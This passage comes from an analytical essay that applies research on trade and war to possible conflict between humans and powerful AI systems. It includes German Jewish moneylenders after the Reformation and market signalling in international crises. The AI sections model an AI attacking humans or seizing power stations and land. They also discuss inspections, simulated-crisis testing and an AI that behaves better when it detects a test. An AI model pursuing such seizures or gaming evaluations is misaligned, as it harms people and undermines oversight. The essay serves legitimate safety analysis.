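Earlier studies could mostly show only correlations. In the 1990s John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that countries that traded more had fewer military disputes. Katherine Barbieri found the opposite, using a measure of how important the trade was to the two countries. Oneal and Russett replied that trade was associated with conflict only among pairs with little occasion to fight, meaning countries that were not neighbours and were not major powers.

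Another problem with Barbieri's work, according to Martin, Mayer and Thoenig's *Make Trade Not War?* (2008), is that she did not control for distance. Countries close together trade more and have more to quarrel about, so leaving distance out can make trade appear to increase conflict. Oneal and Russett accounted for proximity, but *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014) still describes their results as correlations that do not prove causation.

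Findings throughout this literature may not apply to large conflicts. The data that Gartzke and colleagues use, for example, record a dispute whenever one country threatens another with force, and count that threat the same as an invasion. Something that discourages governments from sending a warship to a disputed reef may not be strong enough to stop a takeover.

### Does a costlier war just invite larger demands?

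Gartzke and colleagues accept that trading countries fight less, but deny that fear of losing trade is the reason. The $100 example illustrates their objection most clearly when each side knows the other's costs. If each side would lose $10 in trade on top of the $20 that fighting costs, the bargaining range widens from 30–70 to 20–80.

Trade has made more settlements available, but it also lets a rival who could previously demand $70 demand $80. The settlement becomes more lopsided, and the other side is exactly as close to fighting as it was before.

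Gartzke and colleagues allow an exception when a war would cost one side more than it could expect to win. That side will then give way whatever the other demands. In the $100 example, if B has an even chance of winning, this happens once its war costs exceed $50. Gartzke and colleagues think lost trade will rarely cost that much except in minor disputes. The exception would be little comfort to humans facing a powerful AI, since it keeps the peace by having them hand over the full $100.

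The objection's weak point is that the side making the demand also has trade to lose. In the version where only B knows its war costs, which range from $0 to $40, A's best offer without trade was $40, and a quarter of possible Bs refused it. If A asked for one dollar more, it would gain that dollar from the three-quarters who accept, worth 75 cents on average. But one more B in every forty would fight, and each fight costs A $30, because A gets $60 in peace and $30 in war. That is an average loss of 75 cents, which cancels the gain, so A has no reason to ask for more.

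With trade worth $10 to each side, every possible B accepts $40. An extra dollar would now bring A a full dollar, but a refusal would cost A $40 instead of $30, and a one-in-forty chance of losing $40 is an expected loss of a dollar. A therefore makes the same offer as before and faces no risk of war.

More generally, if trade is worth *a* to A and *b* to B, and the two together come to no more than $20, then A's best offer gives

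chance of war = (20 − *a* − *b*)/80

B's share = 40 + (*a* − *b*)/2.

The chance of war depends only on the total the two sides would lose, and how that loss is divided affects the terms they settle on. If trade is worth $1 to A and $19 to B, there is still no risk of war, but B's share falls from $40 to $31. Gartzke and colleagues are therefore right that a dependent party faces larger demands, but wrong that these demands must cancel trade's benefit to peace. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945, as CSIS recalls, that a country can use trade as leverage when its partner is the more dependent of the two.

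In 2010, Solomon Polachek and Jun Xiang replied directly to Gartzke and colleagues in *How Opportunity Costs Decrease the Probability of War in an Incomplete Information Game*. They analyse a game in which one side doesn't know how much the other would lose from a war, and show that war becomes less likely as the opportunity cost rises. They conclude that signalling isn't needed to explain why trading nations fight less. Signalling may still matter, but their result removes the theoretical reason for ruling out the simpler explanation that the prospect of losing trade deters war.

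Martin and colleagues reach the same result without assuming that one side makes a final offer. In their model, two countries with a dispute choose the negotiating procedure that suits them both best, and either can walk out at any point. Each knows more than the other about how it would fare in a war. Each has a reason to exaggerate its prospects, since that may win concessions, and a reason to play them down, since that makes a deal more likely. When peace is worth little more than war, the temptation to exaggerate is stronger and some disputes end in fighting. Trade raises the value of peace compared with war, so the chance of war falls as the two countries' combined loss grows.

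*De-risking Trade and Global Safety*, by Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig, adds supply chains to this model, so countries buy parts and materials from each other as well as finished goods. Here too, diplomacy is more likely to fail when both countries have less to lose.

The wars discussed so far start because each side is hiding something. Trade can also help with a commitment problem, at least in the first-strike example, where whoever attacked first could expect $55, so no split of $100 could satisfy both sides. If peace also brings each side $10 in trade, a $45 share makes peace worth as much as attacking. Two such shares total $90, which leaves $10 to spare. A safe split exists only if the trade is worth at least $10 to the two sides together.

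### Partners who can be replaced

If trade makes countries more peaceful, globalization should have made the world much more peaceful, but it isn't obvious that it has. Martin and colleagues point out that trade grew quickly before 1914, yet a world war followed, and that trade and conflict both collapsed between the wars. Conflict became rarer after 1945 as trade recovered, but it didn't clearly decline further during the trade boom of the 1990s.

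They argue that a country open to the whole world depends less on any one partner. If it goes to war with one supplier, it can buy more from the others. Trade between two countries therefore lowers their risk of war with each other, while their trade with other countries raises it.

This works only if war does not disrupt trade with third countries. Martin and colleagues tested this using military conflicts from 1950 to 2000. A conflict made trade between the two opponents significantly more costly but had no significant effect on the cost of trading with other countries. They also found that the two kinds of trade had opposite effects on the risk of conflict, as they had expected. To separate cause from correlation, they compared each pair of countries with itself over time, controlled for factors that affect both trade and conflict, and used instrumental variables, the same general method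 as the aviation study.

Overall, three decades of globalization raised the risk of conflict by around 20 percent for countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, but had very little effect on distant countries. The paper also reports that the average distance between countries in military conflict halved over the period, which fits this pattern. It predicts that globalization will make local wars more likely and world wars less likely, since a world war would also cut off alternative suppliers.

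An AI system that could trade with many other AI systems would be in much the same position as a country very open to trade. Suppose it gains $10 from buying a service from humans and could gain $8 by buying it from another AI. Fighting humans would then cost it only $2 in trade. If humans would still lose their full $10, the formula gives a 10 percent chance of war, compared with none if both sides would lose $10. If humans could also switch to another AI and would also lose only $2, the chance rises to 20 percent.

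In Salib and Goldstein's account, AIs could also replace humans, but only by attacking them and putting something more profitable on their land. Here the substitutes are already operating before any attack, and they make humans less valuable as trading partners without removing them. Human workers could be easy to do without and still be useful, and even have a comparative advantage.

The evidence that openness raises the risk of war is more contested than the evidence on trade between two countries. *Does Trade Integration Contribute to Peace?* (2016), by Jong-Wha Lee and Ju Hyun Pyun, which the Cato Institute summarizes, found that global openness also promotes peace, especially between distant countries. In *Atlantic Trade and the Decline of Conflict in Europe*, Reshad Ahsan, Panza and Song used changes in winds and tropical cyclones to isolate the effect of Atlantic trade. They estimate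 that its growth between the mid-seventeenth and early nineteenth centuries reduced the chance that a conflict would begin within Europe by about 14 percent, from a baseline of 2.3 percent. They argue that this was partly because governments feared losing the Atlantic trade if they fought their neighbours. Trade also reduced conflict by raising wages and shrinking armies.

These findings are easier to reconcile if trade's effect depends on whether a war would interrupt trade with outsiders. European wars could spread to the sea lanes, whereas many of the smaller conflicts after 1950 left other trade intact. A companion study by Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, *Civil Wars and International Trade* (2008), found that foreign trade can have opposite effects on civil wars. It may deter those that would destroy the most trade, but it may also make smaller ones more likely, because it gives each side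 a replacement for the trade it would lose at home.

Civil war may be the closer comparison for AI, because humans and AI systems would share power grids, ports and chip factories. A war that wrecked these would also wreck the trade AIs do with each other. But a quick seizure of a few power stations might disrupt almost none of that trade, which would then make it easier for the AIs to bear the losses from the seizure.

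### Past each threshold

How much humans benefit from the opportunity cost of conflict depends on which losses remain. The table applies the formulas to an AI that makes humans an offer without knowing how costly they would find a war. The last column shows how much of the disputed $100 humans keep if they accept.

| | AI loses by fighting | Humans lose by fighting | Chance of war | Humans' share |
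|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain equally from trade | $10 | $10 | 0% | $40 |
| AI has other AIs to buy from | $2 | $10 | 10% | $36 |
| AI barely gains, humans gain a lot | $1 | $19 | 0% | $31 |
| Trade has ended | $0 | $0 | 25% | $40 |
| Trade has ended, but war would disrupt trade among AIs | $10 | $0 | 12.5% | $45 |

Economically self-sufficient AI systems may still gain from buying human work. The third row describes such a world, which is surprisingly peaceful because humans have so much to lose that they accept poor terms. They are still better off than without trade, since their $31 comes with $19 of goods and services. But the peace is uncomfortable because the AI could also threaten to stop trading without starting a war, and losing trade would hurt humans far more than the AI.

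The example also treats the loss of trade as a single sum, but in practice it would be spread over time. Zeng, in *Microchips and sneakers*, points out that economic disruption doesn't last forever, so a state may accept a few bad years in exchange for a permanent gain in territory or political power. Suppose fighting humans would cost an AI $10 a year in lost trade for the four years it needed to build replacements for their work, or $40 in total. If it took land and energy worth $5 a year to it, it would recover that loss in eight years, leaving aside the costs of fighting. An AI that was already self-sufficient might need much less than four years, because it would only be replacing work it found convenient.

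Zeng adds that trade makes states richer and therefore stronger, so a state that profits from it may become unable to promise to keep existing agreements. How serious this is depends on how unequal the two sides already are and how easily they can turn profits into military power. AI systems could probably do this very easily, since computing power bought for ordinary business could also help them plan an attack.

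The end of gains from trade removes what is left of this channel. In the $100 example, the bargaining range shrinks from 20–80 back to 30–70, and in the surprise-attack example, no safe split remains. Feng and colleagues' estimate doesn't support the argument here, because it measures only peace that occurred while trade continued.

Trade with third parties could offer some protection, as the last row shows. If a war with humans would cost an AI $10 of trade with other AIs, the chance of war falls by half, even though humans have nothing to sell. Humans would also get slightly better terms, because only the AI has trade to lose. This works only if the war damages something AIs use to trade with each other, or if other AIs stop dealing with the attacker. In the conflicts Martin and colleagues studied, trade with outsiders mostly continued.

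## German cities after the Reformation: when a minority's services were no longer needed

Feng and colleagues studied countries whose trade was growing. With AI, the trade may end while both parties still live side by side, and something close to this happened in Germany. For centuries, Jews there lent money at interest to Christians, whose Church forbade them to do the same. After 1517, the Reformation allowed Protestants to lend at interest too, while the ban still applied to Catholics. Becker and Pascali (2019), in *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict*, asked whether Jews then became less safe in Protestant cities than in Catholic ones.

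### A business that Christians had closed to themselves

The Church banned its clergy from charging interest in 325 and later extended the ban to all Christians. In 1179 a Church council threatened to deny "notorious usurers" a Christian burial. Another council in 1215 forbade Jews to charge excessive interest, which in effect allowed them to charge moderate interest. Thomas Aquinas defended this as a way to avoid the greater evil of Christians lending at interest.

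Jews had few ways to earn a living other than moneylending, because city guilds kept them out of many trades. They were also well prepared for it, because an ancient religious rule required Jewish boys to go to school, so Jewish men could generally read when most of their neighbours could not. Becker and Pascali found that 71 percent of the occupations listed in an encyclopedia of medieval Jewish communities were in moneylending and insurance.

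Christians found ways round the ban on lending at interest. Italian moneylenders worked under licence in the Rhineland, the Fugger family disguised the interest it charged, and many ordinary people lent in secret. So Jewish lenders could be replaced, though with difficulty. Rulers who expelled them often invited them back a few years later, presumably because they missed the loans and the taxes.

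Becker and Pascali borrow a theory from the economist Saumitra Jha about when a service like this protects a minority. The service, and whatever makes it possible, must be hard for the majority to copy or seize, and the minority must be able to leave. For example, a mob could steal a lender's silver but not his permission to lend. Even then, Jews paid special taxes to rulers for protection, which gave those rulers a reason to allow occasional mob attacks so that Jews would pay more.

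The Reformation made it easier for Christians to take up moneylending, the service Jews had provided. Luther continued to condemn interest in his theology, but Becker explains in the American Economic Association's *The economics of anti-Semitism* (2019) that when city councils asked him whether they had to enforce the ban, he let them tolerate lending. Calvin defended lending more openly, and his city of Geneva capped interest at 5 percent instead of forbidding it. The Catholic Church, by contrast, compared usury to murder in its new catechism. Each territory's ruler chose its religion under a principle the empire adopted in 1555, so nearby cities ended up with different rules about who could lend.

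### Where attacks became more common

Becker and Pascali's main data cover 1,298 cities from 1300 to 1700. For each city and century, they recorded whether Christians killed or expelled Jews there, which happened in 13 percent of cases. They compared cities with a Protestant ruler in 1546 to cities with a Catholic one, before and after the Reformation. As in the aviation study, this comparison rules out lasting differences between the places as the cause, along with anything that raised or lowered violence across all of Germany.

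Attacks became rarer over the period in Germany as a whole, but more common in Protestant cities in the century of the Reformation. Overall, the chance of an attack in a given century rose by 5.2 percentage points in Protestant cities relative to Catholic ones. The two groups had followed similar trends before the Reformation.

If lost need explains this, the shift should be largest where Christians had relied most on Jewish lenders, and it was.

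| Cities | Number | Rise in Protestant cities relative to Catholic ones (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,298 | 5.2 |
| Evidence of Jewish lending before 1500 | 328 | 14.7 |
| No evidence of Jewish lending before 1500 | 970 | 1.7 |
| Some specialization in trade before 1500 | 269 | 14.9 |
| No recorded specialization in trade | 1,029 | 2.2 |

The figures of 1.7 and 2.2 are too small to distinguish from zero. Trade matters here because merchants need credit.

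Medieval records are more detailed for Jewish communities that were attacked, so they may mention lenders more often in violent cities. Becker and Pascali therefore used each city's early trade to predict where Jews would have been lending. This gives a much larger effect of 53 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from about 8 to 98. The method also assumes that trade affected the shift in attacks only through lending, which is hard to be sure of.

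In cities with Jewish lenders and an economy built mostly on trade, most of the relative rise in attacks under Protestant rulers came from a fall under Catholic rulers. Attacks rose from about 30 percent to 40 percent under Protestant rulers and fell from about 40 percent to 10 percent under Catholic rulers.

Across the full sample, Jews lived in about the same share of Catholic and Protestant cities, and the estimate falls only from 5.2 to 5.0 points when Becker and Pascali control for whether Jews were present. So the result probably doesn't arise just because Catholic cities had already driven out their Jews and had nobody left to attack.

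Jews were not safe even when cities needed their services. Over the four centuries, cities with recorded Jewish lenders had an attack in 27.5 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for other cities. Becker and Pascali attribute the difference to larger Jewish communities and fuller records, and to the many cities in the comparison group where no Jews lived before 1500. But the loans that made lenders useful also gave some borrowers a reason to attack them, because a debtor who drove out his creditor might escape the debt. Dorin (2022), in *No return*, describes how medieval authorities expelled Christian moneylenders as well as Jewish ones.

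### Was it Luther?

Protestants may simply have hated Jews more because Luther told them to. In his 1543 book *On the Jews and Their Lies*, he urged princes to burn synagogues, destroy Jewish homes, forbid Jews to lend at interest and expel them.

Becker and Pascali's main reply is that Luther wanted to expel all Jews, whatever their occupation, whereas the shift in attacks happened almost entirely in cities where Jews had been lending. This is good evidence but isn't conclusive, because Luther attacked usury in the same tract, and Becker and Pascali accept that his readers may have directed their anger at cities with Jewish lenders.

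They also compared Luther's followers with Calvin's. Calvin was friendlier to lending and less openly hostile to Jews, so if preaching were the cause, attacks should have shifted more towards Lutheran areas. They generally shifted more towards Calvinist ones, but the difference was rarely statistically significant. The test also sorts cities by their ruler's faith in 1650. Brandenburg's ruler converted to Calvinism only in 1613, so an attack there in the 1500s would count as one in a Calvinist area, even though it happened before any Calvinist ruled there.

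Becker and Pascali used an algorithm to search 88,457 book titles from 1450 to 1600 for anti-Jewish content. The share of anti-Jewish titles was falling before the Reformation and kept falling in Catholic cities. In Protestant cities the decline stopped, and from the 1540s the share was generally higher than in Catholic cities. Luther's tract also appeared in the 1540s, so the difference may reflect its influence rather than economic causes.

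The most useful evidence would be a record of Protestants taking over the lending business, but Becker and Pascali's main source for the years after 1519 doesn't cover lending systematically. Their closest evidence is the Prussian occupational census of 1882, in which Jews had a smaller share of banking in Protestant areas than in Catholic ones.

Politics among Christians may have mattered too. Doten-Snitker (2020), in *Contexts of State Violence*, studied the western part of the empire up to 1520 and found that most cities never expelled their Jews. The rulers who did were trying to strengthen their authority against other Christian powers. The Reformation also upset relations among those powers, so the need for Jews' services was not the only thing that changed in Protestant cities.

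None of the other explanations easily accounts for the large difference between cities with and without Jewish lenders. The reduced need for these lenders probably contributed to the violence, perhaps together with Luther's preaching, which gave an excuse to people who now had less to lose. Becker and Pascali think the preaching helped people coordinate the violence. Becker also told the American Economic Association that economic competition is "by no means the only explanation".

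### Plague towns

The Black Death helps test the economic explanation because it struck Germany almost 170 years before the Reformation, before Protestant theology existed. Many Christians blamed Jews for the plague and massacred them. *Negative Shocks and Mass Persecutions* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2017) examines why some towns did this and others did not.

In their theory, a disaster puts minorities in danger because people look for someone to blame. But if a minority does work that the majority can't easily do, a severe disaster also makes the minority's survivors more valuable. A town that has lost a tenth of its people might think it can manage without its Jewish lenders and traders, but if it had lost half, it would be short of every skill.

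The results fit this theory. The plague made persecution more likely overall, but cities where more people died were less likely to persecute. *Negative shocks and mass persecutions*, the journal version, also compares cities with similar death rates, and persecution was less likely in those where Jews played an important economic role. This comparison matters because mass death might have reduced persecution simply by leaving towns too disorganized to carry out a massacre.

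The need for their services seems to have protected Jews in some towns long before Luther, but it failed to protect them in many others, even while the ban on Christian lending was fully in force.

### When the other side gets stronger

Christian rulers had the military power to expel Jews both before and after 1517. The German case is unusually useful because the need for Jewish lenders changed while the balance of force hardly did.

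The balance of force changed a great deal in North America. Anderson and McChesney's *Raid or Trade?* (1994) explains why settlers and Native Americans sometimes negotiated over land and sometimes fought. In its model, as in the $100 example, each side weighs a fight against a bargain. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* gives better weapons as an example of a change that makes violence more likely by lowering one side's cost of fighting. Anderson and McChesney also point to the growth of a standing army, which let settlers pass much of the cost of a war on to taxpayers elsewhere.

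Military strength also affected the bargains. The American government bought most of the land it acquired early in the nineteenth century and later took land by force. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concludes that the government used its superior strength to pay less in treaties. *Raid or Trade?* counts a treaty as the peaceful alternative to war, but *Settler colonialism coercion and activism* (2020) objects that dealings short of war were often coercive too. A tribe that sold its land cheaply because it expected to lose a war gained little beyond avoiding that war.

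Native Americans became less useful to settlers over the same period. The fur trade had made good relations profitable, but later settlers mostly wanted land. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the violence occurred because settlers no longer needed Native Americans and how much because Native Americans had lost power.

Need and power are easy to separate in the $100 example. A side becomes less needed when its opponent would give up less trade by attacking it. It loses power when its opponent becomes more likely to win or can win at a lower cost. The table shows the most that humans could keep before an AI would rather fight. In the first row, the AI has a 50% chance of winning and loses $20 by fighting. In the second, it has a 95% chance of winning and loses only $2.

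| | AI gains $10 from trade | AI gains nothing from trade |
|---|---|---|
| **Even strength** | $80 | $70 |
| **AI much stronger** | $17 | $7 |

Ending trade costs humans $10 in either row, and losing power costs them $63 in either column. These amounts come from invented numbers, but the two losses need different remedies whatever their size, because training people to do work that AIs will pay for doesn't make a surprise attack harder, and an off-switch doesn't make anyone worth hiring. The Jews of medieval Germany had always been in the second row, without power, which is why so much depended on whether their neighbours needed loans.

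### Humans in the minority's place

In the analogy with AI, humans correspond to the Jewish minority and AI systems to the Christian majority. Humans would lose their protection when AI systems could do for themselves what they used to buy from people, as Jews did when Protestants began lending to each other.

The usury ban also resembles Salib and Goldstein's proposed law against AI systems getting better at certain human jobs. Both would keep the weaker side useful by stopping the stronger side from doing the weaker side's work. The ban lasted for centuries because Christians feared the Church's penalties. It weakened where rulers stopped accepting the Church's authority, and this did not require the consent of the Jews it had partly protected. Salib and Goldstein's law would also depend on an authority that AI systems might stop accepting, and they would not need the consent of the humans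 it protected.

The comparison is too gloomy in one respect, because humans start with much more power than German Jews ever had. Humans own the data centers, run the governments and can still turn the machines off. But AI progress could erode that power along with the need for human work, moving humans from the top left of the table to the bottom right. The German case is evidence only about the move from left to right, in which a group's work is no longer needed.

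The motives also differ. A Protestant lender stood to gain if a Jewish competitor left town, whereas an AI system that no longer needs human accountants has no reason to object if some of them stay in business. It might gain from taking their land and electricity, but that motive is closer to the one settlers had in North America. Becker and Pascali measured the combined effect of no longer needing Jewish lenders and newly competing with them, so their figures may overstate the effect of lost need alone.

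Other differences make the AI case look worse. Jews could leave for another town, and the threat of leaving helped protect them. Humans might be able to move to the territory of a rival AI, as in Thompson's model, or they might have nowhere to go. A ruler who regretted an expulsion could invite the lenders back, but an AI system that wiped out humanity could not bring people back if it later found a use for them.

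An arrangement that had lasted since at least 1215 lost much of its protective effect within a century of the Reformation, and perhaps within a generation. Becker and Pascali record attacks only by century, so the rise in Protestant cities could have come at any time in the 1500s, though it was larger in that century than in the next. The book titles give more precise timing, and suggest that attitudes had diverged about 25 years after the Reformation began. Protestants had to raise capital and find customers before they could replace Jewish lenders. The change might be much faster with AI, because systems that learned to do a human job could be copied to as many machines as were available.

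Hostility lasted far longer than the economic change that helped cause it. In 1898, when Catholics had also long been free to lend, anti-Semitic parties were still about 25 percentage points more likely to run in all-Protestant Prussian counties than in all-Catholic ones. In some Indian ports, tolerance lasted long after the trade that had fostered it declined.

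## Six international crises: do markets carry credible signals?

Christian rulers in Germany hurt themselves when they drove out a lender they needed. A government can also accept such a loss deliberately, to show a rival that it is serious.

Morrow (1999), in *How Could Trade Affect Conflict?*, explains why this deliberate use of trade may matter more than the amount of trade. Like Gartzke and colleagues, he points out that governments demand more from a rival that is afraid of losing trade, so he thinks this fear could make disputes either more or less likely. But trade also gives governments more ways to take costly action short of fighting, and these actions help each side judge how much the other cares about the issue.

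### What a break in trade can reveal

Suppose two parties claim the same stretch of river. One of them is either resolved and values the river at 50, or unresolved and values it at 10, and its rival doesn't know which. This party would lose 20 by breaking off trade. If the rival then gave way, a resolved party would come out 30 ahead and an unresolved one would be 10 worse off. Only a resolved party would break off trade, so the rival can treat the break as a credible sign of resolve.

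The table repeats the sum for other costs. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Cost of breaking off trade | Resolved party's net gain | Unresolved party's net gain | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 | Both |
| 5 | 45 | 5 | Both |
| 20 | 30 | −10 | Only the resolved party |
| 60 | −10 | −50 | Neither |

Breaking off trade shows resolve only if the trade is worth more than 10 and less than 50 to the party that gives it up. Below 10, an unresolved party would break it off too, as a bluff, so the rival would learn nothing. Above 50, even a resolved party would rather lose the river than the trade.

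The rival's losses don't appear in this sum, but they affect what happens next. Gartzke and colleagues imagine a man who proves his resolve by cutting off one of his own limbs. His opponent believes him, but now has more limbs. A useful signal therefore hurts both sides. It also has to use a tie that the government can interrupt, which rules out much of a rival's trade with other countries.

### Capital flight in 1911 and 1956

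Gartzke and colleagues expect investment to carry clearer signals than trade. States sometimes go on trading with their enemies, but when the risk of war rises, investors move their money out or ask for higher returns. A government that keeps up a threat while this happens hurts its own economy, which gives a government that is only bluffing a growing reason to stop.

The first example is the Agadir crisis. In 1911 France sent troops to Fez, then the capital of Morocco, and Germany demanded compensation. Talks broke down in July, and France and Britain began withdrawing funds from German banks. By September the withdrawals had caused a financial crisis that threatened Germany's ability to exchange its currency for gold, and in November Germany accepted a French protectorate over Morocco. France and Britain had put at risk a gold standard that all three countries valued.

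The other example is Suez. On 5 November 1956, while British and French forces were attacking Egypt, the American government started selling pounds. The Treasury secretary told Britain that unless it withdrew, America would keep selling and would block Britain's access to reserves at the International Monetary Fund. Britain ordered a ceasefire the next day.

Both stories have a simpler explanation. Germany may have given way because its banks were in trouble, and Britain because it was about to run short of money. Neither government had to learn anything about the other side's willingness to fight. At Suez it isn't clear that America was willing to fight, since Gartzke and colleagues themselves say one may question whether it would have used force.

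Their statistics leave the same doubt. They studied pairs of countries from 1951 to 1985, mostly neighbours and pairs that included a major power. For an otherwise average pair of neighbours, the chance of a new dispute in a given year was about 1.05 percent. It was 0.28 percent where openness to capital and flows of foreign direct investment were both one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between pairs) higher. The difference is large, but it comes from only about a tenth of their observations, because investment figures were missing for the rest.

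The figures measure how well placed countries were to send signals, not whether they sent any. Gartzke and colleagues attribute the difference in disputes to signalling because they think they have shown that the fear of losing trade or capital can't reduce disputes. Polachek and Xiang's reply removed that reason for favouring signalling. In the same sample, pairs of countries that traded more also had fewer disputes, which either explanation would predict.

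Countries that tied their currency to another country's had more disputes with that country. This fits signalling badly, because the tie gave both of them something valuable to threaten. Gartzke and colleagues suggest that many of these ties were left over from colonial rule and that the weaker country resented them.

### What leaders made of the losses

A researcher can tell a signal from a punishment only by knowing what the recipients were thinking. If a minister wrote in a memo, "they have let their currency fall and still haven't backed down, so they must mean it", that would be evidence of signalling. If the minister wrote "we can't afford this", the losses worked as a punishment.

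In *Observing the capitalist peace*, Dafoe and Kelsey (2014) looked for this kind of evidence in six international crises. They used a formal procedure to choose crises in which market signalling was especially likely to have happened and left traces. They then searched media reports, government documents and other sources to see how far the people involved had treated market losses as a sign of resolve.

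Choosing favourable cases makes this a demanding test of the theory. If a drug fails in the patients most likely to benefit, there is little point in hoping that it works better in everyone else. Dafoe and Kelsey conclude that signalling through markets may operate in major conflicts, but is unlikely to explain much of the link between open capital markets and peace. They suggest that countries with open markets may be peaceful for other reasons. (Ownership could be one, if people with investments to protect vote for peace.)

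Documents could still miss some signalling. Governments make many threats in private, and a signal that works early may end a dispute before anyone calls it a crisis. The crises historians can study may therefore be the ones where early signals failed.

The exception for major conflicts is also important for AI, because a war between humans and AI would be one of the gravest. The statistics on capital and peace count every threat of force, so a mechanism that worked only in the gravest crises would hardly show up in them. Dafoe and Kelsey give good reason to doubt that signalling explains why open economies are generally peaceful, but less reason to think it would be useless in a crisis between humans and AI.

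### Setting the two explanations against each other

Statistical tests that directly compare signalling with the opportunity cost of conflict have given signalling more support. Kim (2014), in *Testing Two Explanations of the Liberal Peace*, studied how countries respond when another country challenges them. A challenger that depends heavily on trade with its target risks a lot, so signalling theory predicts that the target will take the challenge seriously and be less likely to respond with force. Kim found that targets did respond with force less often when the challenger depended more on their trade. This fits the theory, but it could also be because countries that depend on a partner may pick only quarrels too small to be worth a fight.

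Kinne (2014), in *Does third-party trade reduce conflict?*, considered signals from countries outside the dispute, such as the sanctions the United States imposed on India in 1971 over its war with Pakistan. Kinne argues that an outside country is best placed to discourage a war if it depends on trade with both sides. It then has a reason to care what happens to the target, and it can threaten the likely attacker with a costly loss of trade.

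Suppose an outside country's trade with the attacker equals 4 percent of its own GDP and its trade with the target equals 9 percent. Kinne measures the strength of the tie by multiplying the square roots of these shares, which gives 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. He then adds up the products for all outside countries and adjusts the total for the number of countries.

The rival explanation is that the attacker fears losing its own trade with outsiders. To measure this, Kinne divides the attacker's trade with each outside country by the attacker's GDP instead of the outsider's, and keeps the rest of the formula the same.

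In data from 1950 to 2001, moving from the weakest signalling ties to the strongest cut the chance that a country would start a dispute by over 85 percent. When Kinne tested the attacker's losses alone, they cut the chance by about 70 percent. With both in one model, signalling ties still cut it by nearly 80 percent, but the effect of the attacker's losses almost disappeared.

This result depends on separating the effects of two measures that are nearly the same. Their correlation is about 0.8, and they differ only in whose economy goes into one denominator. In the combined model, the estimate for the attacker's losses is so imprecise that it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one Kinne found when he tested those losses alone. But he got a similar answer from two other models that allow for lasting differences between countries, and in both, the estimate for the attacker's losses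 pointed towards more conflict.

He also found that signalling ties had virtually no effect when the outside country could easily take its trade elsewhere. The theory predicts this, since a threat that costs the sender little is hard to believe. Ties to militarily powerful countries greatly reduced disputes, while ties to weak ones had no effect, which suggests that outsiders' disapproval matters mainly when they might act on it.

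Kinne also found that these outside countries imposed sanctions more often in the year after a dispute began, and that their trade ties with the two sides weakened. But Martin and colleagues found that a conflict had no significant effect on the cost of trading with outsiders. Although the studies measure different things, they suggest different conclusions about how much an attacker should worry about other countries' reactions.

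### An AI with no trade to give up

Signals of resolve could be valuable between humans and AI because, as Goldstein argues, the two sides may misjudge each other's strength. Suppose an AI system demands control of a power station and says it will fight for it. It values the station at 50 if it is serious and at 10 if it is bluffing. As long as its trade with humans is worth 20, it can show that it is serious by stopping trade, because a bluffing AI would not give up 20 for a station it values at 10.

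Once the AI is self-sufficient, that trade might be worth only 5 to it. A bluffing system would now give it up too, so humans learn nothing when it does. The AI still gains from trade, so the opportunity cost of conflict still gives it a small reason for peace. But it can no longer prove that it is serious about the power station by giving up trade. Trade therefore stops working as a signal before it stops discouraging conflict, at least in large disputes. In a dispute over something that a bluffing system values at only 2, giving up trade worth 5 would still be convincing.

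Humans wouldn't lose their signal at the same time. If AI services are worth 20 to them, they can show they are serious by giving those services up, whatever the AI thinks of human goods. But a government would need to keep millions of people and firms from secretly using them. If AI systems ran the food supply, giving them up might do more harm than any government would accept, so it might have to give up a smaller service instead.

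If humans boycotted trade with an AI that gained nothing from it, the AI would lose nothing, while humans would lose some of the medicine, industry and perhaps weapons they would need in a war. The AI would believe this signal of human resolve, but it would also face a weaker opponent.

Information about resolve then flows only from humans to the AI. Resolved humans can warn the AI before it pushes them too far, which prevents some wars. But humans who keep using AI services show that they may lack resolve, so the AI can demand more from them. Humans can't tell whether the AI's threats are serious. If they dismiss a serious threat, they may fight a war over a power station they would have handed over had they known.

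### Other ways for an AI to be believed

Gartzke and colleagues note that almost any act that harms the actor can serve as a signal. An AI that wanted to show resolve could destroy some of its own chips or give up trade with other AIs. A loss of 20 from either act would be just as convincing as a loss of 20 from giving up trade with humans. But these acts would harm the AI without harming humans, and it might well prefer to keep its chips for the fight.

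Other AIs could also discourage an attack on humans, as outside countries do in Kinne's account. He calculates the strength of a signalling tie by multiplying the outsider's dependence on the attacker by its dependence on the target. If other AIs gain nothing from humans, the tie's strength is zero, however much the AIs trade with each other. At least one other AI would therefore still have to need humans for its own reasons. Even then, if it could quickly replace the attacker with another supplier, it would be like the outside countries whose ties had no effect.

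Humans may care less about whether an AI is willing to fight than about whether it is willing to keep the peace. An AI could signal that it is peaceful by putting assets at risk. Suppose an AI would gain 30 from a successful attack, and it first places chips worth 40 to it in a building that humans can blow up. A peaceful system expects to keep the chips, if it trusts humans not to destroy them for no reason. A system that plans to attack expects to lose them, so it would rather not hand them over.

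The arrangement depends on humans being able to blow up the building once an attack has begun. If a surprise attack had an even chance of capturing the building before humans could destroy it, the AI would expect to lose only 20 and would come out ahead. With these numbers, humans need to succeed in destroying it more than three times in four. An AI that can make new chips cheaply would also have to hand over many more of them. The arrangement doesn't require the AI to want anything humans produce, but it does require humans to keep some military power.

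Humans could inspect an AI directly, so it would not need to make a sacrifice to send a credible signal. They could count its chips and measure its power supply, which would reduce disagreements about who would win a war. They could also copy the system and test the copy in thousands of simulated crises, which no state can do with a rival's cabinet. But a capable system might notice that a crisis was simulated and behave better than it would in a real one.

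If an AI system refused to let inspectors in, that would be a bad sign, but not proof that it was planning an attack. A peaceful AI might refuse because inspectors could discover how to disable it, just as Japan couldn't safely reveal its war plan in 1904. Inspectors who reported only an agreed list of facts might solve this problem, if both sides trusted them.

They would also have to come back after every major upgrade, because what they learned about one system might not be true of the next. The AI would have to keep letting them in, even after it had become strong enough to refuse.

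## Israeli voters who were given shares: does ownership favour peace?

If market signals don't explain why countries with open capital markets tend to be peaceful, another possible reason is that people with investments vote to protect them. Comparing investors with everyone else can't settle this, because investors tend to be richer and better educated, which could also affect their votes. Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, avoided this problem by giving out investments at random before an Israeli election.

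### Seven weeks of trading

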